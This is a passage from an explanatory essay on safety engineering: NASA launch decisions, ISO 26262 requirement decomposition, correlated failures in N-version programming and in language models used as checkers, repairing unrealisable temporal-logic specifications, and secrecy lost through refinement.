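In 1986 these rules would have made it harder for Reinartz to settle the matter at Marshall. But they might not have helped Thiokol's engineers, because the directive binds contractors only as far as their contracts require. The procedure also works only if somebody uses it, and nobody spoke up when Reinartz asked at the end of the conference call whether anyone disagreed with the decision to launch. Normalisation is harder to prevent, since an independent official can get used to damage too. Weeks, who signed the waiver, worked at headquarters, outside the booster project.

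### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar choice before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Their capsule, Orion, had no backup for its heat shield. Even the Shuttle's redundancy requirement had exempted thermal protection.

The shield's material, Avcoat, is meant to char and wear away gradually as it carries off heat. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, cracks and gas pockets formed under the surface and blew out chunks of the charred layer, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. NASA announced in December 2024 that gas had built up inside the Avcoat because it was not porous enough. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* supports this explanation by reporting that the more permeable parts of the same shield did not lose material in the same way.

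Artemis II's heat shield had the same weakness and was already attached to the Orion capsule. NASA kept the shield and changed the flight path instead (Gizmodo, *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?*). Orion returns by dipping into the atmosphere, rising and then descending again. The new path shortened this manoeuvre to give gas less time to build up. NASA relied on ground tests and analysis rather than testing the change by flying another capsule without a crew.

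Thiokol's engineers had proposed a similar measure in 1986, keeping the imperfect hardware but restricting the conditions in which it flew. On Artemis II, the crew's safety depended on NASA having correctly identified the cause and on its ground tests being close enough to a real re-entry.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking in Orion's heat shield well enough to fly a crew. He had left the agency, so his criticism came from outside its formal dissent process. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day reviewing the findings with outside experts. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that he then declared "full confidence" in the shield. A named, very senior official therefore owned the decision and had looked into the problem himself, whereas Moore,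 who had final authority over Challenger's launch, had not heard of Thiokol's objections. But a public statement of confidence does not replace a signed record of the remaining risk and of the findings that would make it unacceptable.

The crew landed safely. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that, according to NASA's October review, the shield lost charred material in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA's first inspection had already found that the shield performed as it had in ground tests.

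A safe landing alone would be weak evidence that NASA had judged the risk correctly, since Shuttles flew 24 times before a booster joint failed and destroyed one. The drop from 103 to nine is stronger evidence, because NASA's explanation of the damage predicted an improvement on the new path. We can learn little from one flight about how far Orion could have strayed from that path before the damage became dangerous. NASA does not plan to keep relying on this margin. According to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, Artemis II was the last flight of this shield design.

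## Car safety standards: one strict requirement split into two weaker ones

The Shuttle's booster joint had a backup seal that nobody could count on. Car makers also use backup components, and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 relaxes its requirements when those backups can be counted on. If two components can each prevent the same hazard and do not fail for the same reasons, the maker may develop both less rigorously than it would have to develop one alone.

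The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published the standard in 2011. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction.

### Integrity levels and their cost

For each hazard, engineers judge how severe the harm could be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and how well the driver could control it. They use these judgements to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest), or the label QM, for ordinary quality management, if the hazard needs no special safety requirements. Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018) work through an electronic braking system in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*. In their example, losing the brakes on both rear wheels is a level C hazard, while losing them on all wheels, or braking with the wrong force, is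 level D.

A level sets how rigorously engineers must design, check and test. It mainly guards against systematic failures, which come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers can estimate how often a wire will break, but they have no comparable figure for how often programmers misunderstand something.

Every requirement derived from a hazard inherits the hazard's level, and so does the component that implements it. A component with several functions takes the highest level among them. Because of one level D function, a maker may therefore have to develop a whole processor and its software to level D, even the parts that do something harmless.

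Developing a component to a high safety level is expensive. Parker and colleagues use a rough scale on which development costs 10 units at level A, 20 at B, 40 at C and 50 at D. The large step between B and C reflects engineers' experience.

### The permitted splits

ASIL decomposition lets the maker split a level between two components. The software company No Magic lists three ways to split level D: C and A, B and B, or D and QM. An easy way to remember them is to count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, since the two numbers must add up to at least 4. This arithmetic is a convention and doesn't calculate risk.

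| How the maker meets a level D requirement | Sum of levels | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One component at D | 4 | 50 |
| D(D) + QM(D) | 4 + 0 | 50 |
| C(D) + A(D) | 3 + 1 | 50 |
| B(D) + B(D) | 2 + 2 | 40 |
| Two components, both at D | 4 + 4 | 100 |

On this scale, splitting the requirement reduces cost mainly when the car needs two components anyway, since a maker who has to add the second component saves little or nothing. In the braking system of Parker and colleagues, a main battery and an auxiliary battery support different kinds of brake, and all four wheels lose braking only if both batteries fail. Developing both batteries to level D would cost 100 units, while developing both to level B would cost 40.

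The letter in brackets is the level of the parent requirement. B(D) means that engineers develop the component to level B, as its share of a level D requirement. If they split the requirement again, the letter in brackets stays the same, so C(D) can become B(D) and A(D). Anyone who reads the label can see that the original requirement was stricter, whereas the source code of Ariane 5's guidance unit had no such record.

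ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) allows the split only if each of the two new requirements satisfies the original one by itself. In most decompositions, each part covers only some of the parent requirement, so the parent fails if one part is missing. Here the engineers instead divide the rigour with which they develop the two parts.

The two components must also be sufficiently independent. If they aren't, both keep the original level. ISO warns that duplicating a device or program is generally not enough, because both copies contain the same design mistakes. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit, for example, ran the same software as the active one. To lower the level with duplicates, the maker has to show by analysis that they are independent enough, or that anything that could make both fail leaves the car in a safe state.

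The split does not lower the targets for random hardware failures, so two B(D) components must together still meet the level D targets. It also generally doesn't apply to a component that chooses or switches between the two channels, because that component's failure could disable both.

So the maker keeps the requirement, but unless it chooses D and QM, engineers develop neither component to level D against design mistakes. The maker relies instead on the assumption that the mistakes left in one component will not coincide with those left in the other.

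### An example: a brake that must not apply itself

Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, work through an example in which a controller reads several sensors and decides whether to start an electric motor. The motor must not start by mistake, and this requirement is level D. They don't say what the motor does. If it clamped the parking brake, for example, starting it by mistake on a motorway would brake the car without warning.

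Any one of the sensors could trigger a false start, so all of them begin at level D, along with the controller, the motor and the circuit that drives it. The engineers can lower the circuit and the motor to QM without splitting any requirement, because this type of motor turns only if it receives three precisely timed signals, which a broken drive circuit could not produce by accident. With another type of motor, both would have to stay at D.

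The hazard analysis then shows that a false start is dangerous only above a certain speed. The engineers add a monitor that reads the car's speed from its own sensor and blocks the motor above that speed. A dangerous false start now requires two failures, one in the controller and one in the monitor. But the engineers cannot lower any component's safety level until they have shown that the monitor is independent of the controller.

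They first consider running the monitor as a separate program on the controller's processor. The two programs would share an operating system, memory and arithmetic circuits, and proving that no fault in these could disable both looks too difficult. So they put the monitor on a separate chip with its own clock and power supply. The chip follows a fixed set of steps and runs no software. It costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. The chip takes the D(D) requirement, and the complicated controller drops to QM(D).

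The other splits are less attractive than they look in the table. B and B would need two full processors running differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. C and A is possible. In their project the controller took the C and the simple monitor took the A. The reverse might be expected, but the monitor was an older part that the engineers had to reuse, and such a part may be too simple to meet a stricter requirement.

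This split assumes that a false start in slow traffic cannot hurt anyone and that the controller does not share the monitor's speed sensor. Both assumptions are easy to overlook. The original requirement forbids a false start at any speed, but the monitor prevents one only above the threshold. If a false start in slow traffic can hurt someone, the chip alone does not satisfy the original requirement, and the only remaining protection is a controller with no safety rating. If a later designer saves money by having the controller use the same sensor, and the controller also refuses to clamp the brake at speed, then a sensor stuck at zero disables both the monitor and the controller's check.

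### How much a few shared failures cost

Suppose that each of two channels fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 demand in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or a shared misunderstanding of the specification. Write p for the failure rate of one channel and β for the shared fraction. The chance that both fail is

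βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = about 5 in 100,000.

That is roughly fifty times the rate for fully independent channels, even though 95 percent of the failures are still independent. The shared cause accounts for about 98 percent of the joint failures.

Shared failures limit the benefit of making each channel more reliable. If each channel failed a tenth as often, independent channels would fail together a hundredth as often, but channels that share 5 percent of their failures would fail together only about a tenth as often. At the original failure rate, the engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent to get within a factor of two of the rate for independent channels. Ordinary tests would not reveal a fraction that small, because both channels would then fail together only twice in a million demands.

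### Knight and Leveson's experiment

A shared power supply is visible on a circuit diagram, but it is harder to know whether two people who never spoke to each other have made the same mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

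Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, and told them not to discuss it. Each student's program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

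Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected and another group had already tried out.

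The strongest supporters of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, objected that the experiment had used a casual process, with classroom programmers, too little testing and a small problem. They said their own study, which used a stricter process, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance. One of the former students also complained that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most programs were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways.

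Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the result. They point out that the UCLA study counted matching faults but never tested whether the programs failed independently. Unrelated faults can still cause programs to fail on the same difficult input. The students had already tested their programs before the 200 tests, which were only an entry check. In the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, programs failed far more often than Knight and Leveson's, though the two concede that the inputs in one experiment may have been unusually hard. The UCLA specification was longer because it also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run a similar test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

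The reply is convincing on the central question. A better process might reduce shared failures, but the critics had not measured whether it did. Their complaint about students is fair, but it also applies to their own experiments, and nobody had shown that professionals' mistakes would coincide less.

The result is also narrower than people sometimes assume, because voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson report that groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for the average single program. But given the individual failure rates, groups of three independent programs would have failed on only about one input per million, so anyone who relied on independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, still described the question as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability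 Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005).

### Machine learning and the next edition

The second edition of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is still current. It keeps the clause on decomposition and adds guidance on analysing dependent failures. ISO is preparing a third edition. The part with the rules for splitting requirements was a working draft when a comment period closed in March 2026, according to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026). A neighbouring part, on supporting processes, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October, according to ISO's schedule.

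In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL said it did not expect the new edition before 2027. UL expects the edition to give more guidance on machine learning, including how to handle training data. It also says the edition must fit with two companion documents, ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving.

Machine learning needs companion standards because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and leaves out how well a system performs when nothing is broken. A neural network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog may have no fault that an engineer could repair. Such performance limits also make it harder to keep the two parts independent, because fog affects every camera. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware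 and software faults, but that designers can only reduce the common causes of performance limits, for example by using different kinds of sensor.

Researchers are nonetheless considering decomposition for such components. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) discusses it for transformers, the type of neural network also used in language models. Whether this can work depends on how often different models fail on the same inputs.

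### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus reran the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry check. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failures came from two similar conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

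Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice. But much of that gain comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a more varied set of 224 problems, for which twelve models wrote solutions in five languages. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Asking the model to be unconventional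 made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, which worry safety engineers most.

The pattern isn't limited to code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

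In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), a panel of nine models was worth about as much as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5 percent, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Any forecasters will share some errors because the same events surprise everyone, but the correlation between people is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

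### When one model checks another

A developer who cannot make one model reliable enough may add a second model to check it. Like the car maker, the developer then assumes that the second component will usually be right when the first is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this fails in a simple case. They had 15 models, from five families, judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

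P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the price of shared errors.

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the checker's accuracy matters more than its family, since making different mistakes doesn't help if the checker also makes more of them.

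That conclusion fits models that are wrong fairly often. When errors are rare, the first term becomes negligible and the chance of a joint error is close to ρ times the error rate. If two channels each fail once in 1,000, a correlation of 0.05 makes joint failures about fifty times as frequent as they would be if the channels were independent, the same increase as with the 5 percent of shared failures above. A correlation of 0.26 would make them about 260 times as frequent. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays at 0.26 when models become that reliable, but assuming it falls to zero would repeat the mistake that Knight and Leveson exposed.

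A second model can still be worth having because it catches some errors, as voting did in every experiment with programs described here. But the developer cannot multiply the two error rates and present the result as the risk. A better estimate comes from giving both models cases with known answers, especially difficult ones, and counting how often both are wrong. For cases without known answers, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check, which is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite and count how often both models accept both statements. This finds only contradictions, so two models that consistently accept the same falsehood pass it. Errors may also coincide more often when the second model reads the first model's answer than when both judge a claim separately, as they did in this study.

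The parking-brake monitor was useful because it did not repeat the controller's logic. It had its own sensor and made a much simpler check, whether the car was moving too fast for the brake to clamp. A developer can sometimes get a similarly independent check by replacing the second model with a fixed limit on what the first may do, or by giving the second model information that the first did not have. If the only possible check is a second model's assessment of the same material, the developer should treat the two models as only partly independent and keep the stricter requirement on at least one of them.

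## The mine pump: weakening goals that cannot all be met

A car maker can meet a level D requirement by paying for level D components. But some safety requirements conflict so directly that no controller can meet them all, whatever it costs. A standard small example in requirements engineering is a pump that keeps water out of a coal mine. High water can flood the mine, but running the pump when there is methane in the air can cause an explosion.

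The requirements are written in mathematical logic so that software can check them or generate a controller that satisfies them. The example is small enough that an engineer can list every case in which a repaired requirement protects the mine less than the original.

### The goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic treats time as an endless series of steps. Let h mean that the water is high, m that methane is present, and p that the pump is running. The symbol □ means "at every step", ○ means "at the next step", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, write the two goals like this:

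- Water goal: □(h → ○p). Whenever the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- Methane goal: □(m → ○¬p). Whenever methane is present, the pump is off at the next step.

Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, call these goals NoFlooding and NoExplosion. But the water goal does not prevent flooding by itself. It is one part of that larger requirement, and it depends on an assumption about the pump:

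□((p ∧ ○p) → ○○¬h)

If the pump runs for two steps in a row, the water is not high at the next step. Together with the water goal, this means the water can be high for at most three steps in a row. If the water is high at steps 1 and 2, the pump runs at steps 2 and 3, so the water is not high at step 4.

### Why no controller can meet both

The two goals are consistent, because some sequences of events satisfy both, such as one in which the water never rises. But the controller determines only what the pump does, not whether the water rises or methane appears.

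*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes this as a game. The surroundings choose the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and a specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs. In the mine, the surroundings can win by producing high water and methane at the same step. The water goal then requires the pump to be on at the next step and the methane goal requires it to be off, so the pair is unrealisable.

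### Weakening one of the goals

Carvalho and colleagues describe two repairs that other researchers had worked out by hand. One adds a condition to the water goal, so that the pump has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane:

□((h ∧ ¬m) → ○p)

The other version leaves the water goal unchanged and requires the pump to be off only when there is methane and the water is not high. The table shows which of the eight combinations each version allows.

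| High water | Methane | Pump at next step | Original goals | Weaker water goal | Weaker methane goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | off | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| no | no | on | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | off | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | on | – | – | – |
| yes | no | off | – | – | – |
| yes | no | on | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| yes | yes | off | – | allowed | – |
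| yes | yes | on | – | – | allowed |

The original goals allow four combinations, and each repair allows five. The weaker water goal allows the pump to stay off while the water is high, so the mine can flood. The weaker methane goal allows the pump to run when methane is present, so the mine can explode.

If the methane goal must always hold, the weakened water goal is the strongest version compatible with it, because any controller that always meets the methane goal must leave the pump off when both dangers are present.

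Still, that one extra combination removes the three-step limit on high water. Even if methane appears only at every other step, the pump can never run for two steps in a row, so the assumption about lowering the water never applies and the water can stay high indefinitely. The engineers need another protection against flooding, such as ventilation to clear the methane or a rule for evacuating the mine. A pump that cannot ignite methane would be better, because it would remove the reason for the methane goal.

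### Why counting behaviours does not measure harm

One rough measure of a repair is how many new behaviours it allows. If we ignore the assumption about the pump's effect, each step's combination is independent of the others. Over ten steps, the original goals then allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and the weaker water goal allows 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, about nine times as many.

But the weaker methane goal allows the same number, although it risks an explosion instead of a flood. A sequence also counts the same whether it happens daily or once a century. For the same repair, the ratio grows with the length of the sequences, from 1.25 after one step to about 87 after twenty. A refinement can also lose secrecy without adding any new behaviours, so even a count of zero would not prove that nothing was lost.

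### Assuming that the conflict never happens

A team can instead keep both goals word for word and assume that high water and methane never coincide:

□¬(h ∧ m)

The specification is then realisable, and no goal appears to have been weakened. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) starts from a version of the mine pump with this assumption. The goals in that version concern the pump at the same step rather than the next one, but the conflict is the same.

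The risk now lies in the assumption, because a controller generated from such a specification must meet its goals only until the assumption is first violated. After a single step with both high water and methane, the controller no longer has to meet any goal, even at later steps when methane is the only danger. With the weaker water goal, the controller must keep the pump off after every step with methane, whatever has happened before.

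By the count above, the version with the assumption allows 537,395,200 sequences over ten steps, about 55 times as many as the weaker water goal. The extra sequences cannot occur if the assumption is true, but the specification does not rule them out if it is false.

Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose an assumption because it makes the specification realisable, rather than because it describes the real surroundings. Kress-Gazit and Torfah also note that an added assumption may be unrealistic. Ariane 5 showed that a project can keep the protections it chose but lose the assumption they depended on. In the mine, the assumption was doubtful from the start, because high water does not keep methane away.

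Georgescu and colleagues then suppose that the sensors report high water and methane together after the controller is already in use. The engineers have to drop the assumption, which makes the goals unrealisable again. Deleting either goal would be a crude fix. Without the methane goal, the generated controller runs the pump all the time, and without the water goal it never runs the pump. Weakening the water goal instead keeps the pump running whenever the water is high and there is no methane.

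### Finding the conflict

In a mine with two goals, the conflict is obvious. Real specifications can have dozens, so researchers have developed ways to search for conflicts.

In obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier described in 2000, the analyst examines one goal at a time. The analyst supposes that the goal has failed and works backwards through known facts to find conditions, called obstacles, that could have caused the failure. A broken methane sensor, for example, is an obstacle to the methane goal. The analyst then looks for a way to prevent the obstacle, make it less likely or tolerate it, and may weaken the goal if necessary.

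In the mine, a controller could meet either goal alone, so the analyst also has to look for situations in which the goals fail together. Researchers call such a situation a boundary condition. Zhong and colleagues give three tests for it:

- given the known facts, the goals cannot all hold if the situation occurs;
- dropping any one goal removes the contradiction;
- the situation is not just a restatement of "at least one goal fails".

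For the mine pump, "high water and methane coincide at some step" passes all three tests. Zhong and colleagues also list "high water and methane are always present", but this fails their second test. If the engineers drop the methane goal, the water goal keeps the pump running, which lowers the water and contradicts the assumption that it is always high.

Their program, LOGION, relies on the fact that boundary conditions often look alike. It makes small changes to a formula, such as replacing or deleting a symbol, and checks whether the result is also a boundary condition. On almost all of 16 specifications, it found about ten times as many boundary conditions as two earlier methods. That helps engineers find the more general conditions, but it also adds work, because somebody still has to judge how likely and how severe each one is. For the mine pump alone, Carvalho and colleagues started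 with 14 boundary conditions, all from an earlier program.

Another approach is to find an unrealisable core, a set of goals that no controller can meet together but that becomes realisable if any one of them is removed. The mine's two goals form such a core. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) presents an algorithm called Punch that finds every core. Punch finds one core, then removes each of its goals in turn and searches the remaining goals for more cores.

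They tested it on 40 unrealisable specifications that students had written for Lego robots. A typical core contained about five of roughly 25 goals, which narrows where an engineer has to look. But 28 of the specifications had more than one core, and four had at least 100. A repair has to weaken at least one goal in every core, so a team that fixes only the first conflict it finds will often still have an unrealisable specification.

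### Repairing the specification automatically

Some programs go further and propose the repair. AuRUS, from Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, uses a genetic algorithm:

1. It creates variants of the specification, each with an extra assumption.
2. It changes symbols in these variants at random and swaps pieces between them.
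3. It scores each result on whether it is realisable, how much of its text matches the original, and how much of its behaviour does.
4. It keeps the best results and repeats, until it has tried 1,000 candidates or two hours have passed.

One of the assumptions AuRUS starts its search with is that the inputs are never all true at once. The mine pump's only inputs are high water and methane, so this assumption hides the risk that both occur together.

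The method found repairs in every run on all 26 test specifications. For the mine pump, it found 481 on average in about 15 minutes, while random changes produced 31. All the repairs are realisable, but not necessarily safe. Brizzio and colleagues say an expert must decide which repairs are acceptable, and in particular whether any new assumption is reasonable.

To compare behaviour, AuRUS counts sequences. If #S is the number of sequences of a given length that satisfy specification S, the similarity between the original S and a repair S′ is

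½ × (#(S ∧ S′) / #S + #(S ∧ S′) / #S′)

AuRUS converts the formula into a diagram of states connected by arrows, because counting sequences one by one would take too long. It puts the number of arrows from each state to each other state in a matrix. Raising the matrix to the kth power gives the number of paths of length k. The result is approximate, but in a test on ten sets of 50 formulas, it ranked the formulas in the same order as a precise count for nine of the sets. It took about two seconds per set, while the precise count took an hour or more for sequences of ten steps.

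The score has the same problem as counting, however good the approximation. The experiments used sequences of 20 steps. Applying the formula to the mine's two goals by hand, again without the assumption about the pump's effect, gives a similarity of 0.506 for both the weaker water goal and the weaker methane goal. Deleting the water goal gives 0.500. Weakening the water goal and deleting it therefore get almost the same score, although the first runs the pump whenever it is safe and the second may never run it.

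ACoRe, the program by Carvalho and colleagues, starts from known boundary conditions and changes the goals until those conditions no longer cause a contradiction. It does not change facts about the surroundings, so it cannot remove a contradiction by inventing an assumption. It scores each candidate set of goals on consistency, the share of boundary conditions resolved, and similarity to the original goals in text and behaviour.

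On 25 specifications, ACoRe's two genetic algorithms always found at least one repair, and usually gave the engineer a few to choose from. Carvalho and colleagues could compare the results with repairs made by hand for eight specifications, and ACoRe found an equivalent or more general repair for three of them. One was the mine pump, an easy test because even an unguided search succeeded. ACoRe checks only that the new goals are consistent with each boundary condition, which means that some sequence of events satisfies them. This does not guarantee that a controller can meet the goals however its environment behaves.

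### Deciding which goal gives way

None of these scores includes the severity of an accident, and Georgescu and colleagues show why it cannot be derived from logic alone. If an engineer replaces "high water", "methane" and "pump" with the letters a, b and c, the formulas provide no reason to prefer one goal over the other. Once the words are restored, Georgescu and colleagues prefer to keep the methane goal, because breaking it could cause an explosion. Their method therefore ranks two repairs only when one keeps strictly more than the other, and otherwise presents both to someone who knows the mine.

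When an assumption fails, their method first weakens that assumption just enough to fit what happened, and weakens the goals only if the specification is still unrealisable. They report that in their case studies the method found repairs that kept all the original goals. This offers limited reassurance for a mine, because no pump setting satisfies both goals when high water and methane coincide. Any repair that keeps both goals must still assume that the two conditions won't coincide while the controller is following its strategy.

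In *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025), the engineer judges severity in advance by stating a desired property and a weaker critical property that the system must never violate. The program first checks the critical property and stops if the system violates it. Otherwise, it looks for a case that can occur in the system but that the desired property forbids, weakens the desired property to allow that case, and repeats until the property holds.

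Suppose the mine's controller runs the pump only after high water without methane. The desired property is that both goals hold, and the critical property is the methane goal. The program would find one case that breaks the desired property: high water and methane with the pump off. Adding this case to those the desired property allows gives exactly the five combinations allowed by the weaker water goal together with the methane goal. A controller that ran the pump in methane would fail the critical property, and the program would not weaken anything to allow it.

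This is still an untested proposal. Andrew's program handles only statements that don't involve time, and the paper includes no benchmark. In the paper's worked example, a drone with a broken rotor can still land in low wind, but every system satisfies the critical property, so the example never tests the lower limit.

### Work with language models

Researchers now use language models for some of these tasks. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses small models to translate written requirements into temporal logic, and automated reasoning to keep the formulas consistent. That would catch outright contradictions, but a consistency check alone would accept the mine pump's original goals because they are consistent.

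*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps decide what to weaken. When a drone cannot carry out its instructions, a solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints. For each one, the model chooses whether to relax the condition itself (letting the drone pass closer to a building, for example) or its timing (letting it arrive later). An optimisation program then calculates by how much. The model cannot set the numbers, which limits the damage from a bad answer, but it still chooses which kind of protection to reduce. Adding Andrew's critical property would be useful here because it would prevent the model from relaxing some constraints.

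In *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) use language models to negotiate requirements and record the reasons for the result. In one example, a model arguing for safety proposes giving a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to verify its combined sensor data, while a model arguing for efficiency proposes combining the data within 30 milliseconds. ArgRE treats every proposal, criticism and revision as an argument that may attack others. It accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all the arguments that attack it.

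Independent evaluators gave ArgRE's justifications an average score of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a version that merged the requirements without this step. A record of who objected and what changed would have been useful in several of the cases above. But ArgRE's rules automatically count a revision as an attack on both the original proposal and the criticism that prompted it, so an unchallenged revision is accepted even if it doesn't address the criticism. The record shows an engineer the safety model's objection and the revised requirement, but the engineer still has to check whether the revision left the car safe.

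## Secrecy: a guarantee lost although every refinement step is correct

No controller could meet both of the mine pump's goals, so the engineers had to give something up. Secrecy, by contrast, can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up. Engineers can start with a specification that keeps a secret, add detail step by step, prove each step correct, and still end up with a program that reveals the secret.

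The proofs are correct. They show that each new version refines the old one, meaning that it can do only what the old one already allowed. Many safety requirements still hold after any number of such steps, but secrecy may be lost after just one.

### A correct program that reveals its secret

Suppose a system holds a secret bit, h. Its specification allows it to output 0 or 1, whatever h is. Whoever wrote the specification imagines something like a coin toss. The programmer notices that h is already in memory and is always 0 or 1, so the program outputs h.

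| Secret | Output | Specification | Program that outputs h | Program that always outputs 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | allowed | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | allowed | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | allowed | – | possible |
| 1 | 1 | allowed | possible | – |

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses almost the same example. Both programs in the table are correct refinements because the specification allows everything they do.

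If h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an observer learns nothing about h from the result of a coin toss, but learns the whole secret, one bit, from the output of the program that prints h.

Real specifications often leave choices like this open. If a message format lets unused bytes have any value, a programmer can leave whatever was last in that memory, which might be a password. Processor specifications often don't fix how many instructions a chip runs before it responds to an interrupt, a signal to deal with something else. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that a chip could respond immediately only when a secret bit is set and still refine its specification.

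### Why secrecy depends on the whole set of runs

Both programs can produce the run in which the secret h is 0 and the output is 0, but only one of them leaks h, so this run alone is not enough to tell whether a system keeps h secret. An output of 0 reveals h only if the program never outputs 0 for the other value of h, so the programmer introduced the leak by removing the runs in which it did.

Removing runs cannot break an ordinary safety requirement, because such a requirement only forbids certain runs, but it can break secrecy, which requires certain runs to exist. In this example, any output that is possible when h is 0 must also be possible when h is 1, and vice versa.

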